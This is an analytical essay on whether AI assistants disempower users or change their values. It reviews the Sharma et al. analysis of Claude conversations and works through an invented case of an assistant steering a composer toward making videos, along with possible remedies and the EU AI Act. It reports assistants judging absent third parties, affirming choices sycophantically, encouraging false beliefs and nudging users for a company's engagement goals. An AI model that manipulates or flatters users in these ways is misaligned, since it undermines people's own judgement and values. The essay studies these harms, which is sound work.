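Records of ordinary use show what people do outside experiments, when no researcher has arranged the situation or set them a task. Sharma and colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has any of the three faults in their forest example: inaccurate beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions that don't fit her values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a patient's position with a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands his own health. Whether the patient is harmed depends on how the doctor uses that power.

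For value judgements, the potential lies in how far a user delegates them to the assistant. The study uses a scale with four levels:

- **None:** The assistant helps the user work out what she thinks. If she asks whether to leave a partner who doesn't share her hobbies, it asks how much that matters to her.
- **Mild:** The user occasionally asks for a verdict but keeps her own authority. For example, she asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the assistant says yes.
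- **Moderate:** The user regularly treats the assistant as the judge of right and wrong. A single exchange can be enough if the stakes are high, as when a student torn between art and engineering asks what to do and the assistant insists that the parents are right about engineering.
- **Severe:** The user systematically hands over moral judgement, for instance by asking about divorce, parenting, work, politics and money and saying that she trusts the assistant's judgement more than her own.

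If the assistant only agrees with a value judgement the user has already made, this counts as "none". The scale therefore measures who makes the judgement, which makes it more relevant to how a value is formed than to whether the user endorses it.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these. On 350 ratings from 50 conversations, it matched a human rater exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Since one level can separate mild from moderate, the reported rates are rough. In a separate check, the small model wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that contained something moderate or severe.

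The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. The table gives the main results.

| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential | 0.076% of conversations | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Main evidence that it happened | The user states or acts on a false belief that the conversation encouraged | The user adopts a value because of the assistant and later disowns it | The user acts because of the assistant and later regrets it |
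| Detected | 0.048% | None | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe potential for distorted beliefs. Rates vary greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and of those on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly consults an assistant about her private life.

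The researchers examined 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements. Users nearly always asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely argued with the answer. Most often, the assistant judged someone's character, typically that of a partner, relative or colleague whose side it hadn't heard. In one group of conversations about extramarital affairs, it called the affair "choosing authenticity". A user who repeats that phrase to explain her decision may be using a standard that the assistant supplied.

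### Ratings, trends and who did the study

Users tend to like these conversations. Sharma and colleagues also studied 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions all received a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false. Conversations in which users regretted an action received a lower share, as expected, because they were identified by that regret.

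A thumbs up is a very weak endorsement, since it shows only that the user was pleased at the time. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that training AI on such reactions overlooks how repeated use affects people's agency and their understanding of themselves. Sharma and colleagues tested this concern on a company's preference model, a system that scores an assistant's possible replies during training. They gave it up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that disempower the user. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't make disempowering replies much more common, but it didn't do much to reduce them either.

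In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain this, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models but was too gradual for the release alone to explain it. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the assistant. Or people may have sent in fewer ratings about technical mistakes because the models made fewer of them, leaving a larger share about personal matters. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that Claude was becoming more harmful.

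Two of the four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and a Claude model did the rating. Anthropic has an interest in low numbers. But outsiders don't have access to these conversations, and the team published its instructions to the rating model and several results that are unfavorable to Claude. Other researchers can use the instructions to study other assistants, which may well have different rates. Until an independent group can check the ratings on the same kind of data, the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

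### Why regret is the wrong marker for changed values

The rates in the table correspond to about 720 conversations in which a user had come to hold a false belief and about 270 in which a user regretted an action. The users with regrets had often sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and some wrote afterwards, "It wasn't me". An endorsement test works well for these users because they still had the values they used to judge the message.

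The study found no distorted value judgements in its sample of 1.5 million conversations. This is strong evidence that whatever the rating model was set up to detect is rare. If it occurred in one conversation in 500,000, a sample of this size would contain three cases on average, and there would be only a 5% chance of finding none. But the model was not set up to detect changed values as such.

The model counted a case only if the same conversation contained evidence that the user had taken on a value from the assistant and later regretted it, felt uncomfortable about it or disowned it because of the assistant's influence. This rule can find only people who still hold enough of their old values to object to the change. Imagine two women who ask Claude about a quarrel with a brother and come to accept that nobody owes their family anything. One returns to the conversation a week later and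 writes that Claude talked her into something she doesn't believe. The other lives by the new principle for the rest of her life and is glad of it. Only the first woman's case would count, although the second woman's values have changed far more.

The instructions also list signs that a user's values have developed legitimately. For example, she may feel clarity or relief about her new view, or say "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". These signs are sensible in most cases, but Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed into loving long hours at the office, would show them too.

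The study treated false beliefs differently. A user who said she was convinced of something false could count as a case even if she didn't regret it. Most of these users went on believing, so requiring regret would have excluded most of the cases. The researchers didn't need regret as evidence here because an outsider can often check whether a belief is true, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether a value is really the user's own.

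One group of conversations may include cases the rule missed. When users asked about their spending, dating, careers or gaming, Claude often told them what they should do. According to the summary, they frequently adopted its prescriptions "as their own standards without independent moral reasoning". If this is accurate, they acquired values from an assistant. But a language model wrote the summary, and the researchers found that such summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations. Some of those users may also have forgotten their new standards within days.

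Sharma and colleagues are clear that finding no cases isn't evidence that there were none. They compare the users they may have missed to people who gradually lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. They also had no confirmed example to test this part of the rating system on. It apparently did flag some conversations that users had rated, since the study reports that users' approval of them was below average. The result does show that users very rarely come back to the same conversation to disown a value they got from Claude.

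### How people say it feels

Surveys and interviews can reveal things that transcripts leave out. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) compared people's experience of creative work done with and without AI, in three experiments with 651 people in Britain and the United States. People felt less authentic about the AI-assisted work and less connected to it. They also reported less motivation and more guilt, shame and disgust. The loss of authenticity was statistically linked to a sense that the work contained less of their love, even after accounting for the effort it took and how good they thought it was.

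This is evidence of alienation that people feel, so it bears on the endorsement test. But they felt distant from a piece of work rather than from their values or projects. A poet who finds that a poem doesn't sound like her may care about poetry as much as ever, and she notices the problem because her standards are intact. Her guilt may also come from expecting other people to think less of her for using AI.

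We may learn least from the feelings of people whose values are most open to influence. Carson and colleagues cite research in which using AI reduced experts' sense of ownership and agency more than novices'. This may be because AI displaces skills and judgements on which experts have built their identities. A student who has written with an assistant since she was fourteen may feel no loss, because she never had a style of her own to compare with.

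Patients with brain implants are a more dramatic example of how feelings can vary. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to part of the brain. In a 2006 study, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people who had this treatment for Parkinson's disease. Many could move much better but said they no longer felt like themselves. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues later interviewed 18 people who had the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and some felt they had become more themselves.

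The current changes patients without giving them a reason to change, so it bypasses their judgement completely. Yet some patients welcome the result as a return to who they really are. Their view can be compatible with a formation test, because they chose the treatment and Mele makes an exception for bypassing that a person arranges herself. But their reports show that feeling like oneself is not a reliable sign of how a change came about. Doctors can turn the current down and ask the patient again, but there is no comparable way to switch off a standard that a user has learned from an assistant.

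What people say about their values can also change while they are being asked. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which participants chatted with an AI companion called Day for a month. A language model then used the chats to estimate each participant's answers to a standard questionnaire about their values. About 64% of its estimates were within one point of the participants' own answers.

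When the researchers showed 20 participants both versions, five preferred the AI's portrait of their values to their own. Some participants had good reasons to doubt their own answers. One had misread some of the questions, and another explained that Korean habits had led her to choose the middle of the scale. But some found the AI's explanations so persuasive that they revised their understanding of themselves on the spot, and several noticed themselves doing so. Having an assistant interview its own users about whether they endorse their values would take little effort, but the assistant could easily influence their answers.

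In a related study with Day, Yun and colleagues used an interview close to Christman's revised test, in which a person learns how a value arose and then says whether she wants to be rid of it. Participants first reviewed their month of conversations with Day. They then read extracts from other people's conversations, which helped them see what was peculiar to them and what Day did with everyone. Finally, the researchers showed them Day's hidden workings, including its profile of them and its goals for the conversation. Everyone saw Day differently afterwards, though they still talked about it as if it wanted things. Yun and colleagues were asking about Day's agency, but the same steps would work for asking about users' own values.

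### What it would take to catch a changed value

No single study described here could have identified a user who had thoroughly changed and was happy about it. Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials, interviews with users, and analysis of many conversations with the same person. One study could combine these with the methods that other researchers have used.

Researchers would first measure how much weight people give to different considerations by having them make many concrete choices, as Keswani and colleagues did. For an assistant, the choices might be between jobs, ways to spend a weekend or ways to handle a quarrel. Researchers would then randomly assign people to different versions of the assistant rather than take it away from some of them, because few regular users would agree to go without one for long. After six months, people would make the choices again. If only one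 group's standards had moved in a certain direction, the difference between the versions would be the likely cause.

That would show only whether the system changed its users. To find out whether the new standards were their own, someone independent of the company would interview the users who had changed most, ideally after a few weeks away from the assistant, and show them their earlier choices, their conversations and what the other versions had done. A user would fail the revised formation test if she then wanted her old standards back, and pass it if she was content, though the objection about Beth would still apply. Asking about her original choices one at a time would help, since she might remember why she made them.

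Companies are in the best position to run such a study, since they already run A/B tests and hold the records. Outside researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to share their conversations, as Yun and colleagues did, but those volunteers may be more reflective or less concerned about privacy than most users.

The researchers would also have to look at more than the average effect, because an assistant might affect mainly vulnerable users, as Williams and Carroll's chatbots did. If it moved 2% of its users by 20 points on some scale and didn't affect the rest, the average would move by 0.4 points, which a study of a few thousand people could easily miss. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting the effect if they looked separately at users who are isolated or distressed, or who ask the assistant about everything.

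## A case judged from start to finish, and the choice of remedy

Nobody can run a randomised trial on one person, but someone judging her case may be able to use the results of a trial on others. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

Marta works in a tax office and composes in the evenings. For three years she has been writing a string quartet for four friends to play. In January she starts letting an AI assistant plan her evenings. It schedules time for composing, but it also suggests that she film short clips at the piano and post them on a video app owned by the same company as the assistant. She can decline any suggestion with one tap but seldom does. By week 26, she hasn't opened the quartet for two months. She used to ask whether a piece was worth hearing twice, and now she asks how many viewers watched to the end. When her sister asks how she feels about this, Marta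 says she is content.

The company had tried several versions of the assistant and kept the one whose users posted the most videos after six months. It had also withheld the suggestions from a random group of users. Hardly any of those who resembled Marta in age, job and time spent composing took up video.

| Hours a week | At the start | After 26 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta, composing | 10 | 2 | −8 |
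| Marta, making videos | 0 | 9 | +9 |
| Similar users without suggestions, composing | 10 | 8 | −2 |

Similar users who got no suggestions lost 2 hours on average, so the suggestions account for about 6 of the 8 hours that Marta lost. This assumes that she would otherwise have lost the average amount. If her cellist moved abroad in March, that may explain some of the 6 hours. The company picked the comparison group at random, which matters because users who had switched the suggestions off themselves might have been unusually committed composers, and the estimate would then be too high.

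An average can also be misleading about one person. Suppose 40% of similar users with suggestions fell to 2 hours or fewer, against 5% of those without. Then of every 40 users who fell that far with suggestions, at most about 5 would have done so anyway. The suggestions made the difference for the other 35, or about 88%. Marta is probably one of them, but nobody can be sure.

### The verdicts

The system very probably changed one of Marta's goals, since she has dropped a three-year project and begun to judge her music by a different standard. A change in her hours alone would show only that her behaviour had changed.

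The company has moderate power over her evenings, because she now plans hardly any of them without the assistant and the company can change the assistant's suggestions at any time. She has almost no power over the company in return.

It is still unclear whether the new aim is her own. She is content and could have declined every suggestion, but she doesn't know how her evenings came to change, and the assistant may have helped make her content.

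The first thing to do is to tell her, because her reaction is the evidence that is missing.

### Telling her what happened

It is better for Marta to hear this from her sister than from the assistant, which could influence her answer. Her sister shows her the calendars for January and June, the unfinished quartet, the figures for similar users and the company's reason for choosing this version. Marta then spends two weeks without the assistant before she decides.

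In one version of the story, she keeps the new aim. She says that the quartet had become a duty, that she had been avoiding it since the autumn, and that she likes having listeners. She is annoyed with the company but doesn't want her old evenings back. Although she is judging the new aim partly by standards she acquired along with it, it then counts as hers, and nobody should push her back to the quartet.

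Her verdict doesn't excuse the company. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish "descriptive autonomy", which a person has if she meets the conditions for governing herself, from "normative autonomy", her right to be treated as someone who can govern herself. A website built to mislead its visitors violates that right even if experienced users recognize the deception. Similarly, Marta may end up with an aim of her own even though the company treated her as a means of getting more videos.

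In the other version of the case, she plays through the quartet, finds it better than she remembered, and says she would never have given it up for clips if she had seen what was happening. The new aim is not her own, and she has become estranged from an older aim that was. Knowing this won't by itself get her composing in the evenings again, because she may still catch herself wondering how many people would watch. She might ask a friend, or even the assistant, to keep three evenings a week free for it.

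If the purpose is only to undo the effect of the suggestions, the target is 8 hours a week rather than 10, because similar users who did not receive them lost 2 hours. But Marta may want to spend 12 hours on the quartet, or none on it and 8 on something new. She still has to decide what she wants now, because the estimate covers only the system's effect on her.

She could also give a mixed answer, keeping the videos but regretting the quartet. Then only part of the change needs a remedy.

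### If she had asked for the push

Suppose the hours are the same, but in January Marta told the assistant that she wanted to get into video and asked it to push her even when she would rather stay at the piano. She arranged the influence herself, so the new aim is presumably hers. She could also have foreseen much of what she would lose, because she had about 10 hours a week for music and 9 hours of video had to come largely out of composing.

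Her request doesn't settle the case, because she asked for a push towards video and may never have agreed to stop writing the quartet. If she told the assistant in April to ease off and it kept pushing, her request doesn't cover the pushing after that.

It also matters whose idea the request was. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that after a long dialogue with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell what a user would have said she wanted from what the system suggested and she accepted. If the assistant asked, "Would you like to grow your audience?" and Marta tapped "yes", this version is much closer to the original one. An investigator would need a record of who proposed the aim as well as who agreed to it.

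### Which remedy answers which fault

Marta's case contains several faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Fault | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| She didn't notice the change | Disclosure, friction, prompts to reflect | She may ignore them |
| The company's objective rewarded the change | Penalties or caps on the shifts a system causes | They block welcome changes too |
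| The goal fits her badly | Goals she can edit, a record of her values that she can inspect | The record may influence what she values |
| She can't hold the company to account | Exit, ways to contest decisions, outside scrutiny | Someone must have power over the company |

If Marta keeps her new aim, she needs no help with the aim itself, but there is still reason to correct the faults in the company's conduct. If she had asked for the push, a penalty on the shift would have got in her way.

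### Helping her notice

To protect people from value changes they don't notice, Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", which means deliberately interrupting someone's smooth use of a product so that she thinks about what she is doing. For example, before Marta accepts a third week without composing, the assistant might ask whether she meant to stop. Designers have proposed similar interruptions for privacy settings. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how well friction supports reflection.

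Stopping the user at every small change would exhaust her, so Buijsman and colleagues also want systems that adapt to each user's values. She would then have fewer shifts to review. This makes sense for someone whose culture is poorly represented in the system's training data. But an assistant that had adapted perfectly to Marta in January might never have introduced her to video, which in one branch of the case she is glad to have found.

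There are good reasons to doubt that disclosure works. Buijsman and colleagues report that in the 2023 experiment, where people wrote about social media with a slanted assistant, about 30% of participants detected the slant when it contradicted their own opinion, but only 10% did when it agreed with them. Once a system has changed someone's view, she is among the people least likely to notice its slant. Marta would probably not look for an explanation in June, so it has to reach her without her asking.

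Explanations of AI systems haven't worked well either. In the studies Buijsman and colleagues cite, explanations from current techniques didn't help users accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, or predict what the system would do next. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that a user-friendly explanation can be a satisfying story that doesn't represent what the system is doing. "We suggested this because you love music" might be true of Marta but leave out the company's interest in videos.

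These findings count less against the disclosure her sister made. Marta needed only two calendars and a sentence about how the company chose between versions, not an explanation of how the model calculated its suggestions. The company could provide the calendars and the sentence without understanding how its model works, though most people might not read them.

Dividing the work differently may help more than adding explanations. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which consultants who let a language model write the first draft of a report did 23% worse at solving the problem than those who wrote it themselves. In a trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and together they detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists. Buijsman and colleagues draw a lesson about keeping skills, but it also applies here. If Marta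 sketched each week before seeing the assistant's plan, she would have 26 records of what she wanted. If composing gradually disappeared from the sketches, she could see when her wishes began to change.

### Removing the reward for steering

Telling Marta the truth does not change the company's incentive, so its next version will again be whichever one gets the most videos from people. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on recommenders, propose estimating before deployment how a new system would shift its users' preferences. They train a model on records of past use, use it to predict how users would respond to the new system, and penalise shifts that stray too far from ones they consider safe.

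Their simulations suggest that such predictions can rank systems correctly while overrating the bad ones. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender had a true total of 6.33 across the three scores they used, but the trained model estimated 8.91. The penalised one had a true total of 16.05 and an estimated 14.87. A company relying on the estimates would have chosen the better system while underestimating how much better it was. But few companies will adopt the penalty unless someone requires it, because it reduces engagement.

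Marta's figures show how the caps on preference shifts from *Constructive Alignment* would work. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, the paper allows behaviour to stand in for them. The baseline here is the path of similar users without suggestions. If both changes were steady, then in week $t$ the suggestions were costing her $6t/26$ hours of composing. Over the whole period, that adds up to

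$$\sum_{t=1}^{26} \frac{6t}{26} = 81 \text{ hours}.$$

A cap of 3 hours on the difference in any one week would have stopped the assistant from pushing further after week 13. A cap of 40 hours on the running total would have stopped it in week 19.

The same caps would have stopped an assistant that was leading Marta's neighbour, hour by hour, to write songs instead of watching television. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will also fall on harmless shifts, because no list of safe ones can be complete. A different baseline helps in some settings. *Constructive Alignment* suggests using a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system, since pupils are supposed to change. But the paper concedes that using no intervention as the baseline works badly if the person's existing preferences involve something like addiction, and that someone must still decide which changes count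 as improvements.

Marta is the natural person to decide about most of her evenings. A sensible cap would exempt changes she has asked for, and when she reached it, the assistant would ask her about the change instead of blocking it. In week 13, it would tell her that she was composing 3 hours less than similar users and ask whether it should continue. A cap that only prompts a question is weaker than one that stops the system, but it does much less damage when the change is good. *Constructive Alignment* also argues that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a service that only chooses background music may not need a cap.

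### Goals she can rewrite

Even if the company had no stake in videos, "hours spent" and "viewers who watched to the end" would be poor measures of what Marta cares about in music. An assistant that protected 10 hours a week for composing could still leave her writing pieces she didn't like. She needs to be able to replace the assistant's measure with her own, even one the assistant can't count.

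Edelman and colleagues want assistants to act as stewards of a user's values. If someone says she wants to live healthily, the assistant would find out whether she means vitality and enjoyment of exercise before optimising her blood tests. It would keep a structured record of her values that she could inspect and contest. One format they discuss describes a value by what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. Marta's record from January might list whether a piece rewards a second hearing and whether her friends will enjoy playing it. An assistant with that record would have had grounds to question a plan made of clips.

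There is some evidence that people can state values in this form. Edelman and colleagues describe a study in which a language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. People who first said she should follow the Bible later mentioned things like a chance to talk to mentors with more life experience. In a representative sample, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

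But an interview that gets people from a slogan to a considered value could also give them a value they didn't have before. Edelman and colleagues treat the difference between real help with moral thinking and subtle manipulation as an open research question, and say that work of this kind is still mostly theoretical. The record would be safer if Marta wrote the first version herself and each later change carried a date and the name of whoever proposed it. It must also be easy to change, or an assistant might hold her to the quartet long after she had good reason to give it up.

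del Valle and Lara (2023), in *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, build such concerns into a product from the beginning. They break autonomy down into competence and authenticity, arrange the results of their analysis in a hierarchy of values, and apply it to the design of an imaginary recommender.

### Holding the company to account

A right to refuse gives people little control if they are penalised for using it. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether patients asking for opioids might be addicted. Doctors may prescribe more than it advises, but it then labels them as overprescribers, and they risk losing their licences. Marta, by contrast, can refuse any suggestion without penalty, but she has no say over which version of the assistant she gets or what the company rewards.

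Being able to leave would give Marta some protection, particularly if she could take her calendar and her record of values to a competitor. Someone outside the company also needs to see its tests, because Marta couldn't have discovered from her own screen that the company had chosen her version because of the videos it produced.

Users would have more influence if they bargained together. Edelman and colleagues suggest AI "market intermediaries" that negotiate for thousands of consumers at once. Instead of paying a subscription, the intermediary would pay the assistant's maker according to how much users benefited by their own values. This would address both the company's incentive to steer users and its unequal power over them. But if payment depended on whether users said their lives were going well, the company would have a new incentive to change what they counted as going well. Edelman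 and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### Whether the European ban reaches a changed value

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

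The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim at, or result in, a material distortion of people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
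4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines mention values when they explain that a technique can be subliminal if a person is unaware of how it affects her decisions or her "value- and opinion-formation". But this passage only helps to identify the techniques. If a system changed what someone cared about but not what she did, it would not meet the third condition, and if her new behaviour did no serious harm, it would not meet the fourth. The ban therefore covers a change in values only if it leads to harmful behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's underlying goal as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions, which is a broader aim than the conditions achieve.

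Marta's case would probably fail. The company couldn't defend itself just by saying nobody planned the effect, because the guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques without any human intending it. But the suggestions she received were visible and easy to decline, so they probably didn't impair her ability to make an informed decision. The larger obstacle is showing enough harm, because she has lost 6 hours a week of an unpaid hobby and the European Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly. Her case would be stronger if she were a professional who had lost her commissions and the income from them. The guidelines are not binding, and authorities have to assess each case individually.

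Marta could still complain, since anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may do so. Other European law, such as consumer protection law, also applies to practices the ban doesn't cover.

Widening the ban to cover any change in values would be hard, because a law against AI systems that alter what people care about would also apply to an AI tutor that gets a pupil interested in Bach. Requiring companies to disclose what they optimise for, and to let outsiders check it, would do more for someone in Marta's position without making an official judge her taste in music.

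### Who decides what is good for her

All of these remedies are open to the objection that someone else is deciding how Marta should live. The objection is weak against showing her two calendars or letting her edit her goals, stronger against a cap that quietly changes what the assistant offers her, and strongest against a ban that removes the product for everyone.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, make a similar complaint about rules for chatbots that speak as if they care about their users. Rules that restrict these chatbots for everyone take support away from isolated people, including students whose suicidal thoughts had eased when they used a companion chatbot. They may also drive users to unsupervised services. Other rules restrict use only by groups labelled vulnerable, such as older adults. The label then becomes a reason to override what a person says she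 needs, while people outside the listed groups get no protection.

Xu and colleagues would respond to situations instead. They would assess the user's state, the topic, the pattern forming in her exchanges and how the product works, and drop the assessment when the situation ends. They make some allowance for group membership, especially for minors. A chatbot may shape what a child expects of relationships before she is able to question it, and the conversation may show no sign of this.

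Marta's situation showed recognisable signs of vulnerability, though no list of vulnerable groups would include amateur composers. She was relying on one assistant for every evening, a long project was disappearing from her calendar, and the company gained from what replaced it. Asking her about that pattern suggests that she may have missed something, without implying that she can't judge for herself, as long as the assistant accepts her answer and stops asking.

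Protection can also create the vulnerability it is meant to prevent. Xu and colleagues call this kind of vulnerability "pathogenic". If the assistant asked Marta every Sunday whether she was being true to herself, she might come to rely on it for the answer.

### What recommenders can do for people

Bonicalzi and colleagues warn against judging recommenders by the ideal of a self free from outside influence, so it is no objection that Marta wouldn't have thought of video by herself. A recommender can leave someone more attention for the choices that matter to her by filtering out irrelevant options, and it can suggest possibilities she would never have considered.

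People often misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, so Bonicalzi and colleagues think a recommender can sometimes give a clearer picture of a person's tastes than she has herself. Marta could be an example in the version of the case where she kept her new aim, if she had gone on calling herself a composer of quartets mainly because her old teacher admired them.

They worry when a system exploits common weaknesses to steer people towards what serves someone else, instead of following the preferences that users see as central to who they are. They also describe a less deliberate danger, in which recommenders sort people into broad categories and each round of suggestions can make a category more important to a person's picture of herself. If the assistant classes Marta as a "content creator" and plans her evenings accordingly, she may come to think of herself as one.

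Bonicalzi and colleagues suggest asking users which categories they recognise themselves in, but accept that many would find this hard to answer. If people knew themselves well enough to correct the system reliably, they would have less to learn from it. The system could get around this problem by showing users the evidence for its picture of them. In February, the assistant could have shown Marta that she had finished every short piece she began in the past year but not one movement of the quartet. She could have checked this against her drafts, then spent a month writing miniatures to see whether she missed the longer work.
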